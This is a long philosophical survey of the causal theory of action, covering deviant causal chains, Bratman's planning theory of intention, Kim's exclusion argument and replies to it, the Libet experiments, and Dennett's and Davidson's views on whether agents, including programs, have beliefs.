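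The coasting car shows that guidance can't simply be a longer stretch of ordinary causing. While the driver sits still, his intention isn't moving the car, and his guidance consists in what he *would* do if something went wrong. A causal theorist must also explain whose guidance it is. A person's pupils adjust to changes in the light, but the person doesn't guide them. Frankfurt distinguished guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism that we can't identify with the agent. A causal theorist who wants to draw that line without assuming the notion of agency will probably say that the guidance is the agent's when the agent's intentions do the guiding, but this brings back the question of how the intentions must do it.

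### What Davidson concluded

There is still no agreed solution. Sensitivity and guidance come closest, and most later proposals develop one or both using psychology, for example by looking at attention or at the fine-grained intentions that control muscles. Alvin Goldman thought that scientists, not philosophers, should describe the right causal route. Pears disagreed, because anybody can see that something is wrong with the causal route in the climber's case without knowing physiology. Our ordinary concept of intentional action must therefore already include some requirement about the route, even if we can't state it.

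Davidson was pessimistic for a more general reason. If we could list every condition under which beliefs and desires produce an intentional action, we would have a law of behaviour: whenever these conditions hold, the person acts. We would no longer need the phrase "cause in the right way", or even the word "cause". He called the unavoidable mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance". But, as in 1963, he didn't think anyone would find an exact law in terms of beliefs and desires, because people can want something, believe they know the best way to get it, and still fail to put the two together.

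Davidson did not abandon the causal view because of this. In "Intending" (1978) he called his reduction ontological, not definitional. He meant that acting with an intention involves only attitudes, an action and the relations between them, with no mysterious act of will in addition. He did not promise to define intentional action in those terms. Critics regard this as giving up the account's main goal, and some of them take the failure to find a definition as evidence that the whole approach is mistaken. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rival accounts arguably have parallel problems, so deviance may not be a reason to prefer any of them.

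### A state of being settled

Mele's repair depends on intentions, but Davidson's 1963 theory did not treat them as separate states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson then thought that "the intention with which" someone acts does not refer to any state of the person. On this view, saying that a man is nailing boards together with the intention of building a squirrel house just means that he wants a squirrel house and believes that nailing boards will help.

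By 1978 Davidson had noticed that a person can intend to build a squirrel house and never start. In such a case there is no action to redescribe, so the intention must be a state of some kind. If that state exists before the person acts, it would be odd for it to disappear when they begin. For example, someone writing the word "action" still intends to write the "c" while writing the "a".

Davidson denied that an intention is a belief about what one will do. A man pressing hard on a page to make ten carbon copies may seriously doubt that he is succeeding, but if the copies come out, he made them intentionally. Reasons for intending to do something also differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. If a squall is coming, the fact that reefing the sail will keep the boat upright is a reason to intend to reef it, but is not in itself evidence that one will. Davidson concluded that an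 intention is an all-out value judgement that the action is desirable.

Michael Bratman thought this left out half of what intentions do. *Two Faces of Intention* starts from the fact that people are "planning creatures" who often settle in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is choosing between a holiday in Poughkeepsie and one in Daytona Beach. She has time for only one and judges them equally desirable. Comparing their desirability won't decide the matter, but once she forms the intention to go to Daytona Beach, she can stop deliberating.

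Once she has settled on it, the intention has to persist. If she expected to change her mind every morning, she would have no reason to book a hotel, and her friends couldn't arrange to meet her there. The intention also gives her new problems to solve, such as how long to stay and how to get there, and it rules out other plans for the same week. Desires don't work like this. She can want to spend that week in both places without being irrational, but she can't sensibly *intend* to.

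This is why Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans rather than combinations of belief and desire. A strong desire to do something, combined with a belief that one will do it, doesn't seem to amount to an intention either. A man trying to quit smoking may want a cigarette more than he wants to abstain, and expect from experience that he will give in, before he has decided whether to smoke.

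Not everyone accepts that intention is a separate state. Neil Sinhababu defends a theory with only beliefs and desires. Someone who holds such a theory can say that a desire becomes an intention when it is strong enough and has combined with a belief about means. The holiday example is awkward for this view, since neither desire is stronger. Sergio Tenenbaum argues that the demands Bratman places on plans are the same ones that apply to any action already under way, so we need no special state to explain them. Most causal theorists have nevertheless followed Bratman. Adding intentions doesn't eliminate deviance, since the causal chain then has another link at which it can go wrong.

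### The standard story

In 1992 David Velleman gave this picture the name "the standard story of action". In his summary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a desire for an end and a belief about the means jointly cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. Velleman was summarising it in order to complain that it leaves out the agent, but his version has become the usual one. With the results of the debate about deviance added, the mature standard theory is as follows:

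1. The agent has a desire for some end, or another attitude in its favour, and a belief that acting in a certain way would achieve it.
2. The desire and the belief cause an intention to act in that way, and the intention causes and guides a movement of the agent's body.
3. When these states produce the movement, the agent has acted. The agent does not have to contribute anything else.
4. The movement is an intentional action because it has these causes and they work in the right way.

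Unintentional actions, such as alerting the burglar, come in through Davidson's test of 1971.

| Clause | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 1. Desire and belief | Agents have mental states with content, which can be satisfied or unsatisfied, accurate or inaccurate. |
| 2. Causing and guiding | Those states are causes of what the body does. |
| 3. Nothing else to contribute | The agent's part in an action reduces to the part that those states play. |
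| 4. Intentional because of its causes | We can analyse an action into a movement, which need not have been an action, plus the right kind of cause. |

A philosopher can accept some of these assumptions without the others. Davidson, for example, was confident that reasons are causes but despaired of spelling out what counts as "the right way" in clause 4.

The theory does not require conscious awareness or reasoning, though people often associate both with agency. The agent need not be conscious of the relevant mental states, as with the clerk whose mind was on the weekend. Nor must the agent reason before acting. In Davidson's example, a cook adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. It is enough that the cook has attitudes from which, with time and awareness of them, the cook *could* have reasoned that adding sage was a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that few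 philosophers would accept that all our actions might be like this, but the four clauses do not rule it out.

The theory also does not require indeterminism, the view that earlier events do not fix everything that happens later. Its clauses require an intention to have causes, but they do not require those causes to leave the outcome open. Davidson thought the freedom to act was itself a causal power.

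Finally, clause 2 mentions a body but does not specify what it must be made of or require it to have working limbs. Pears imagines a child born with all his motor nerves severed. A therapist connects the broken ends to dials and teaches him to send particular impulses when she calls out their names. Eventually he can send them with the dials disconnected. Pears thinks that producing these effects inside his nervous system would be the child's basic action, although no part of him visibly moves. The child is still a living thing, but none of the four clauses requires an agent to be alive.

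## From 1970: whether mental states cause what people do

The clerk's finger comes down on the key because muscles contract, and the muscles contract because nerves fire. On the standard theory, the finger also comes down because the clerk wants more disk space. Davidson had to explain how both could be true, since in 1963 he had held that reasons cause actions and that nobody would find an exact law connecting the two. His explanation, in "Mental Events" (1970), starts from three principles that seem to conflict:

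1. Some mental events cause physical events.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair. A strict law has no exceptions and no "other things being equal" clause.
3. No strict law connects mental events, described in mental terms, with physical events.

Davidson defended the third principle by considering how we work out what people think. If the clerk says that the file is old, this is evidence of a belief only if the clerk understood the question and wanted to answer truthfully. To check that, we have to ascribe more beliefs and desires, and we keep adjusting the whole set so that the clerk appears reasonably rational. Descriptions in physics don't have to meet this standard of rationality. Davidson concluded that mental terms would never correspond exactly to physical ones.

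If the clerk's wanting space causes the finger to move, then by the second principle a strict law covers these two events. By the third, that law can't describe the first event as wanting, so the event must have another description, which Davidson took to be physical. The wanting is therefore a physical event, presumably in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that Davidson meant each premise to be acceptable to opponents of monism, although together they require it. The view is a monism because it has only one kind of event, and anomalous because no strict laws apply to mental events described as mental.

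The identity holds between particular events. Another clerk's wish for space might be a quite different physical event. Davidson added that the mental depends on the physical, or "supervenes" on it, so that two people can't differ mentally without differing physically. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* compares this to a *Mona Lisa* from a dot-matrix printer. The dots determine what the picture looks like, so nobody can alter the picture without altering the dots.

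Ted Honderich (1982) objected with an example. Two green French pears push the pointer of a scale to the two-pound mark because of their weight, and their being green and French is irrelevant. If the event in the clerk's brain moves the finger because of its electrical and chemical properties, the fact that it is a desire for disk space may be just as irrelevant. Davidson replied in 1993 that an event has the same effects however we describe it, and that the relevance of a property depends on the effect we are asking about. The color of the pears might attract a customer, for example.

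The reply doesn't remove the worry. On the standard theory, the desire must both cause the action and make sense of it. If the features that make sense of the action contribute nothing to causing it, it is again puzzling why people so regularly do what they have reason to do. Capraru's argument for the causal theory depended on solving that puzzle.

### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, developed the worry into an argument against everyone who thinks that mental properties are distinct from physical properties and still affect what bodies do. It runs roughly as follows:

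1. Mental properties depend on physical ones. The clerk's wanting space depends on some state of the clerk's brain.
2. Mental properties are not identical to physical ones.
3. If a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. So something physical is enough to make the finger move.
4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two causes really do each produce it independently.
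5. Actions do not regularly have two independent causes.
6. So the clerk's wanting space, as something distinct from the brain state, does not cause the finger to move.

The exception in premise 4 is for coincidences, as when a house burns down because somebody drops a match at the moment lightning strikes the roof. It would be bizarre if every human action were like that, and in any case the desire depends on the brain state, so the two do not occur together by chance.

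Kim notes that premise 3 doesn't by itself rule out non-physical causes, because a movement could have both a physical cause and a mental one. Premise 4 is needed to exclude the mental cause, and it doesn't refer to minds or brains.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough* describes the argument as a reductio, which assumes that mental states have effects and derives a contradiction. Keeping that assumption requires rejecting one of the premises. Some dualists reject premise 3, but they must then reconcile their view with the conservation of energy and with a century of neuroscience that has found physical causes for many kinds of behaviour. Most of the discussion concerns premises 2 and 4.

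### Identity, proportionality and difference-making

Kim gave up premise 2. If wanting space is just a certain brain state, there is only one cause. Davidson's identity of events is not enough for this, because the argument is about properties. Kim's view also faces Hilary Putnam's old objection that creatures with very different nervous systems can share a mental state. A shark and a person, for example, can both be hungry for fish. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim answered that the person's hunger is one physical state and the shark's is another, and that "hunger" is only a concept that we apply to both. But then the shark and the person have no property in common that explains why they both go looking for fish.

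Kim thought that this kind of reduction would work for beliefs and intentions, which we can define by what they do, but not for the felt quality of experience. If he was right, the states that the standard theory requires do cause behaviour, but phenomenal consciousness does not. That is awkward for a machine-ethics version of the theory like Himma's, which makes consciousness a condition of agency.

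Other philosophers reject premise 4. Some say that a desire and its brain state can both cause a movement because they are so closely related, just as a boxer's fist and the boxer's knuckles both move the punching bag. Critics reply that the close relation guarantees only that the desire accompanies the brain state, as a shadow accompanies its owner, and not that the desire causes anything.

Stephen Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, gives the desire a causal role. He had argued since 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it should include enough to produce the effect and no unnecessary detail. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else sees a scarlet target and pecks. The scarlet color was enough to produce the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality*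 (2021), Yablo makes the stronger claim that the peck was caused by the target being red, not by it being scarlet.

Yablo thinks a mental state is related to a brain state much as red is related to scarlet. If a headache makes somebody wince, and the person would still have winced had slightly different neurons produced the same headache, then the exact pattern of neurons, like scarlet, includes detail that made no difference, so the headache is the better candidate for the cause.

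*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) disputes the comparison of mind and brain to a color and its shades. Shades of a color exclude one another, so a surface that is scarlet all over can't also be crimson all over. The paper argues that the physical states behind a mental state don't exclude one another in this way, and that the relation between mind and brain differs from the relation between a color and its shades in two other ways. If so, Yablo needs another reason to think a desire and its brain state don't compete.

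Yablo's own principle also creates a difficulty about content. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet like Earth except that its rivers contain a different liquid, which looks and tastes like water. A person there who was internally just like the clerk would want that liquid instead of water, but would reach for a glass in the same way. So what the desire is about seems to be an unnecessary detail. Yablo answers with W. V. Quine's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof. Many different brain states could have amounted to this desire, and no anatomical description picks out all and only those states. What they have in common is their relation to the roof, so mentioning what the desire is about is the simplest way to identify the cause.

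List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, keep the pigeon example but drop the claim that minds are related to brains as colors are to shades. They treat causes as things that make a difference. *F* makes a difference to *G* if and only if (i) *G* is present in every relevantly similar situation in which *F* is present, and (ii) *G* is absent in every relevantly similar situation in which *F* is absent.

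They illustrate this with a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. The cause of the recovery is a dose of at least 150 mg. It isn't "more than 50 mg", because a patient on 100 mg would have stayed ill, which violates (i). It isn't "exactly 150 mg" either, because a patient on 200 mg would also have recovered, which violates (ii).

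They then apply the test to an experiment on intentions. Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded from neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of spikes give the same average rate. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit and its neurons fire in one particular sequence. If the sequence had been slightly different but the intention the same, the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. The particular sequence therefore fails (ii), while the intention passes both (i) and (ii).

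On this account premise 4 is false, because the intention causes the movement even though the sequence of spikes is sufficient for it. The intention can even exclude the exact firing pattern as a cause, which is the reverse of what Kim feared. But if a monkey made a very specific movement only when its neurons fired in one exact sequence, the cause would be the sequence and not the intention. In other cases both are causes. List and Menzies conclude that we have to examine each system to find out what the causes are.

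The result about the monkey depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. It assumes that if that exact sequence had not occurred, another sequence realizing the same intention would have occurred in its place. List and Menzies defend this assumption by pointing out that people normally expect a causal claim to hold under small changes in circumstances. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account and offers an alternative that casts doubt on their claim that exclusion fails for difference-making.

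Kim's more basic objection was that the problem had always been about causation as production, where one event brings another into existence. He considered this a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means being sufficient for an effect, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill would wrongly count as a cause of his not becoming pregnant.

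List and Menzies's reply challenges Kim's argument, but difference-making doesn't give the standard theory everything it needs. Like other counterfactual tests, it has trouble with backup causes, as when Larry would have gone to Gus's anyway because he was thirsty, and they explicitly set such cases aside. Their account is a good answer to the claim that brain states leave intentions no causal role, but it can't also be the full account of acting for one reason rather than another.

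### The same argument about a program

The exclusion argument applies to computers as well as brains. Suppose the language-model agent has an internal state that represents the customer file as old. That state depends on the voltages in a set of chips, but it is not identical to any particular pattern of voltages, since the same program could run on different hardware. Each change of voltage has a sufficient electrical cause. Premises 4 and 5 then imply that the state representing the file as old does not cause the delete command.

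Critics of Kim have long worried that if neurons exclude desires, chemistry may exclude neurons, and particle physics may exclude chemistry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kim's reply that his argument applies only where the competing properties belong to the same thing, as a person's desires and neural properties do. A 10 kg table, for example, can tip a scale to 10 kg, which neither its 6 kg top nor its 4 kg pedestal can do alone. Many critics reject this reply because the top and the pedestal can do it together. But even if the reply works for tables, it doesn't protect programs, because representing a file as old and being in a certain total electrical state would both be properties of the same running machine.

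So anyone who treats the clerk's goals as causes can't consistently deny that a program's goals are causes because "it's really just electricity". The replies apply to programs too. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies the difference-making test to artificial systems. He argues that a system has causal control over what it does if citing its representations and goals sometimes explains its behaviour better than citing its low-level states.

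For the deletion, this would mean changing the state that represents the file's age while leaving the rest alone, and then changing the exact voltages while leaving that state alone. If the command changes in the first case and not in the second, the representation is a cause of the command. That result would satisfy the causal part of the standard theory, but it would not show that the representation is a belief. List treats intentional agency as a separate condition.

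### Mistaken reports of reasons

These arguments are about whether intentions *could* cause movements that brains also cause. Several experiments seem to show that our reasons and conscious intentions often do not in fact cause what we do.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) reviewed many studies in which people explained their behaviour by reasons that could not have been the real ones. In one of their own studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the experimenters asked for reasons, and nearly everybody denied that it had played a part when asked directly.

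Some readers of Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the reasons people give are never causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nisbett and Wilson rejected this conclusion, and that their research had serious methodological problems. They thought people work out why they acted by interpreting themselves, much as an observer would, rather than by seeing the cause through introspection, though such an interpretation can still be correct.

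This fits Davidson's theory fairly well, since he had allowed for such a mistake in the case of Charles's poisoner. The experiment is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on people's answers to "Why?" to settle what they were doing, but even for them it is a limited one. A shopper had to pick some pair, and had no good reason to prefer any of them. Position helps explain why the shopper picked the pair on the right, but not why the shopper was picking stockings at all. The obvious explanation is that somebody had asked and the shopper was willing to help.

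### Libet's experiment and its successors

In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet asked participants to flick a wrist whenever they felt the urge, while watching a spot move quickly round a clock face. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first noticed the urge. Electrodes on their scalps recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that researchers already knew to precede voluntary movement. On average, this activity began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and participants dated the urge to about 200 milliseconds before it, so the brain activity came first by about 350 milliseconds. Libet concluded that people do not consciously initiate their movements.

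Later researchers tried to predict individual choices. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) scanned people who were choosing freely between a left and a right button. Patterns of brain activity predicted the choice up to seven seconds before participants reported making it, but with only about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Using 256 neurons from one region of the frontal lobe, they predicted an upcoming decision to move with more than 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patient reported it.

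These studies address some complaints about Libet's methods, such as his reliance on signals averaged over many trials, but they don't establish his conclusion. We would expect a 60% success rate if the early activity were a slight leaning towards one button that the person could still go against. Even a perfect prediction would not show that the later intention had no effect, because the early activity might cause the intention, which might in turn cause the movement. The standard theory doesn't require an intention to be the first cause in that sequence.

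It also matters which intention we mean. Libet's participants had consciously agreed to flick their wrists during the experiment, and they formed that intention well before the readiness potential. In Davidson's terms, each movement was intentional under the description "flicking my wrist as they asked". It is much less clear whether it was also intentional under the description "flicking it at exactly this moment".

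Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) proposed that the moment of movement is largely a matter of chance. In their model, activity in the brain's motor system drifts up and down at random, and a movement begins when it crosses a threshold. The instruction to move at some point raises the activity close to the threshold, and random fluctuations then carry it across. The model explains why the readiness potential looks like the start of a decision. Researchers find the potential by aligning many trials at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before. Every trial ended in a crossing, so activity must on average have been rising just before it. The average therefore slopes smoothly upwards even if no decision to move occurred until the end of the slope.

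To test this, the researchers sometimes interrupted participants with a click, which was the signal to move at once. The model predicts that people will respond fastest when their brain activity already happens to be near the threshold. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up that resembled a readiness potential, even though participants could not have predicted the click.

If the model is right, the brain may commit to moving at about the time people say they feel the urge, and the 350 milliseconds do not separate an unconscious decision from later awareness of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, in the model, chance plays this role only when no evidence or reasons bear on when to move, and reasons do bear on most everyday decisions.

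Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared the two sorts of decision. Participants chose between pairs of charities by pressing a button with the left or right hand. In some trials the choice could decide which charity received $1,000. In others both charities would receive $500 whichever button the participant pressed, so the choice was arbitrary. The usual readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but there was little or no readiness potential before the choices that mattered. The study had only 18 participants, and the absence of one signal doesn't prove that conscious deliberation was in control. But the result removes much of the reason for treating a spontaneous wrist flick as a model of how people decide things they care about.

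### How much consciousness the theory needs

Even if Libet had been right about all human action, that would not refute the standard theory as Davidson understood it. As his example of the cook with the sage illustrates, the attitudes behind an action need not be conscious at the time. A brain process that begins before awareness could be the start of an unconscious intention. Libet's claim threatens the common belief that our *conscious* intentions start our actions, and any version of the account that includes that belief.

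Davidson's answer leaves open how much consciousness action requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the standard account rarely say how often conscious intentions must come before actions, or whether the attitudes behind other actions must at least be accessible to consciousness. So much behaviour can be automatic because it can serve a broader conscious intention, as when a driver changes gear without thinking about it on the way to a chosen destination.

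The psychologist Daniel Wegner made the more sweeping claim that conscious intentions preview actions but don't cause them. He relied on cases in which people feel that they are doing something they aren't, or do something without feeling that they are doing it. Such cases show that the feeling of control is fallible, but they don't show that intentions usually have no effect, just as optical illusions don't show that eyes are usually useless.

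Evidence on the other side comes from experiments that change people's intentions and then observe what they do. Sheina Orbell and colleagues (1997) asked some women to write down when and where they would examine their breasts for lumps during the next month. Among women who already meant to do so, all of those who wrote down a time and place carried out the examination, compared with 53% of those who did not. This is close to the test that List and Menzies describe, since the groups differed in whether they had formed a specific plan, and their behaviour differed accordingly. Wegner could answer that the brain activity underlying the plan made the difference, and the conscious plan did not. Experiments of this kind cannot settle the question, because nobody can give a person the plan without also giving them a brain state that realizes it. Choosing between the two explanations requires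 a view on premise 4 of Kim's argument.

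## From 1971: whether agents need beliefs and desires inside them

People who debate whether desires and intentions move our bodies assume that we have them. Most defenders of the standard theory understand them as mental representations. On their view, the clerk is an agent partly because the clerk has these representations, and a program that behaved the same way might not be an agent. Dennett developed the best-known alternative, starting with the example of a machine.

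### The chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the currents through the circuits, which would work in principle but take an absurd amount of effort. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks down, but the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. The player's best hope is the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move, given the goal of checkmate and the information the computer has, and expecting the computer to make it.

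Dennett thought it a small step to call the computer's information beliefs and its goals desires. He thought doubts about whether it *really* has beliefs were misplaced, because he had defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who prefers to speak of "belief-analogues" will make the same predictions. We also treat animals this way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied mice.

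Dennett did not think such predictions explain intelligence, because they assume that the system is rational. A theorist who describes part of a brain as sending messages has taken out a "loan" of intelligence, and must then explain that intelligence by finding a mechanism that does the job without understanding anything. Successful prediction also doesn't confirm any particular account of the mechanism. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the intentional stance with the standard theory, because a convenient way of predicting how the clerk's finger will move doesn't seem to be a cause of the movement.

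### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs are more than useful fictions. He began with a grid of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, while "ten black, ten white, repeated" is far shorter. If the printer makes mistakes, an exact description must also list the exceptions, and with enough of them it is no shorter than the full list. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found that description.

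Dennett then applied this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Mathematicians have proved that arrangements of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so one of them could play chess, though it might need some ten trillion cells. Anyone could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to each cell. Someone who recognised the chess player could instead predict it by working out White's best move, which would take far less calculation but occasionally give the wrong answer. Dennett thought people's beliefs are real in the way this pattern is.

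Jerry Fodor thought beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour also exists among structures in the brain, which he thought of as sentences in a language of thought. Dennett replied that many small processes can together produce a pattern that none of them resembles. He quoted Anscombe's remark that practical reasoning describes "an order which is there" when people act with intentions, rather than their actual mental processes. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* summarises one of his examples, in which Mary is a person, Ruth copies Mary's design, and Sally has a different design but simulates Mary. Dennett counts all three as the same intentional system, so the pattern in Mary's behaviour does not imply a similar pattern in her brain.

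Dennett argued that beliefs still have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by take the sign to mean predicts this better than its lettering does. He argued that anyone who finds such a pattern has found a causal power. List and Menzies would probably agree, since changing the belief changes the behaviour.

Dennett's view has more difficulty with the question of which of two reasons a person acted on. He allowed that two observers might interpret a woman differently and predict her behaviour about equally well in the long run, yet disagree about whether she will decide to kill herself. In such a case, he thought, there might be no deeper fact about which of them is right about her real beliefs. If so, there may be no fact about whether Charles's poisoner acted from kindness or to get him out of the way, and Davidson's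 1963 argument relied on there being one. Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation can fit a person, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) points out that *Real Patterns* leaves it unclear how much of a realist Dennett was. The 2022 paper offers a stricter test, under which a physical system clearly has a pattern only if a short program could compute the interpretation used to find it. This would exclude contrived interpretations, such as treating the jostling molecules in a brick as moves in a chess game.

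### A machine that looks up its answers

The usual objection to judging by behaviour alone comes from Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose programmers store in a machine every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. Whenever somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

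A realist about mental states can say that the machine may print "I'd take an umbrella" after "It's raining", but has no state that represents the rain and could combine with other states to produce new conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses the ability to use the contents of such states as premises in practical reasoning, as did Anscombe and Davidson.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of conversations would be too long to store. If a conversation had just sixty turns, with a hundred sensible remarks available at each, the list would contain 10^120 conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Anything that converses well for an hour must therefore produce its replies without such a list, so good conversation is some evidence of suitable inner organisation. But the size of the list doesn't refute Block's claim, which was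 about what intelligence is.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The machine says only what its programmers have told it to say, like a suitor reciting love poetry that a friend whispers to him. This reply is difficult to separate from Block's own view, because we can tell that the suitor is reciting only from where he gets his lines, not from the lines themselves.

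Block's example doesn't show that a language-model agent lacks beliefs, because a language model doesn't store a list of whole conversations. But it does show why a realist can't conclude that the program has beliefs just because it gives fluent reasons for deleting a file. A realist will want the evidence about internal representations that researchers have since collected.

### Davidson's argument from language

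Davidson set a much higher standard for belief in *Rational Animals* (1982). He argued that propositional attitudes, such as the belief that it is raining or the desire that it stop, are what make an animal, or anything else, rational. He also argued that only creatures with language have them. He declined to decide whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came into existence.

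Davidson took an example from Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up at the oak. We would naturally say the dog believes the cat is in the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree around, so does the dog believe the cat is in the oldest tree? He doubted that a dog could think of anything as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

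This suggests that beliefs come in large sets, but Davidson recognised that it doesn't prove they require language. His main argument was:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief.
2. A creature has the concept of a belief only if it has language.
3. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

Davidson supported the first premise with the case of a man who thinks there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and finds none. Davidson thought the man could be surprised only if he noticed that what he had believed differed from what was true, so he must be able to think about beliefs. Davidson also thought that any creature with beliefs could be surprised. As for the second premise, having the concept of a belief means understanding that a belief can be false, and therefore that things may not be as one takes them to be. Two speakers who communicate about a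 shared world have this contrast between what is believed and what is true. Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to show that nothing else could provide it.

Florida State University's *Donald Davidson* reads the argument as a defence of Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. Most writers on animal minds reject the argument, usually by denying its first premise. A dog can expect food, find its bowl empty, and look elsewhere without thinking about its own expectations. Children are also a problem for Davidson. Before the age of about four they commonly fail tests that ask what someone with a false belief will do, yet three-year-olds plainly have beliefs about where their toys are. Some experiments on where infants look suggest that children understand false beliefs much earlier, so the tests may underestimate them. But few people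 would stop ascribing beliefs to toddlers if those experiments turned out to be wrong.

The oak example shows that we can't say precisely in English what the dog believes. The dog may sort trees in a way that no English word matches and still have a belief.

Without language as the dividing line, it is still hard to say which animals have representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers ascribe them whenever doing so best explains the animal's behaviour, but Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, which need not be about anything, can sometimes explain the behaviour as well as a desire can. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, looks for the difference in how a creature deals with obstacles. Her imaginary bee registers nectar behind a barrier and keeps flying at it, whatever the evidence that it can't get through. Her cat is stalking a pigeon when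 it notices a large dog, so it retreats and watches until the dog has moved off. The cat needs states it can update and something like a desire that new information can hold in check, but it doesn't have to think of the dog as a *reason* to retreat. How a creature deals with obstacles seems a more sensible place to start looking for beliefs and desires than whether it can speak.

Davidson's condition would also have an odd result. It excludes every cat but doesn't automatically exclude programs. Producing sentences wouldn't be enough for a program to meet it, because the program would also need to grasp that beliefs can be false.

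### Whether anyone has beliefs

Paul Churchland (1981) questioned whether even people have beliefs. He regarded commonsense psychology as a theory that explains what people do by unobservable states and rough generalisations, such as that people who want something and see how to get it usually try. Like any theory, it could be false. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and when they found a better theory they concluded that phlogiston did not exist. Churchland expected scientists to reach the same conclusion about beliefs and desires, because commonsense psychology explains little about sleep, learning or mental illness, has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and uses categories that don't fit well with those of neuroscience. If this view, eliminativism, is right, nobody has ever met the first clause of the standard theory.

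Churchland never denied that commonsense psychology predicts behaviour well. Dennett therefore asks what a replacement would have to offer. We can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them, but making the same prediction by tracing the light to their eyes and the signals through their nerves would take far too long. A more accurate theory would be a poor replacement if nobody could use it. This is a good reason to keep talking about beliefs, but it doesn't show that beliefs exist if, as Fodor thinks, they must correspond to structures in the brain.

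Critics also argue that eliminativism undermines itself, because to assert something sincerely is to express a belief, so if there are no beliefs, nobody can sincerely assert that there are none. Churchland compared this to arguing that people who deny the existence of a "vital spirit" must be dead, since all life depends on it, and that their words are therefore meaningless. That argument assumes the theory in dispute, and Churchland thought the critics' argument does too. His answer removes the appearance of contradiction, but eliminativists still need an account of assertion, evidence and error that doesn't mention beliefs, and they have not produced one that is widely accepted. Until they do, the predictive success of commonsense psychology is the better guide to whether beliefs exist. Eliminativism also wouldn't help anyone who wants to count the clerk as an agent but not the program,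 because it denies that either has beliefs.

### Skill without representation

Other critics accept that people have beliefs but deny that people need them to act. Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, pointed to skilled coping, in which people respond to a situation without stopping to think. For example, a driver eases off as a lorry pulls out, and a jazz pianist responds to a phrase from the bassist.

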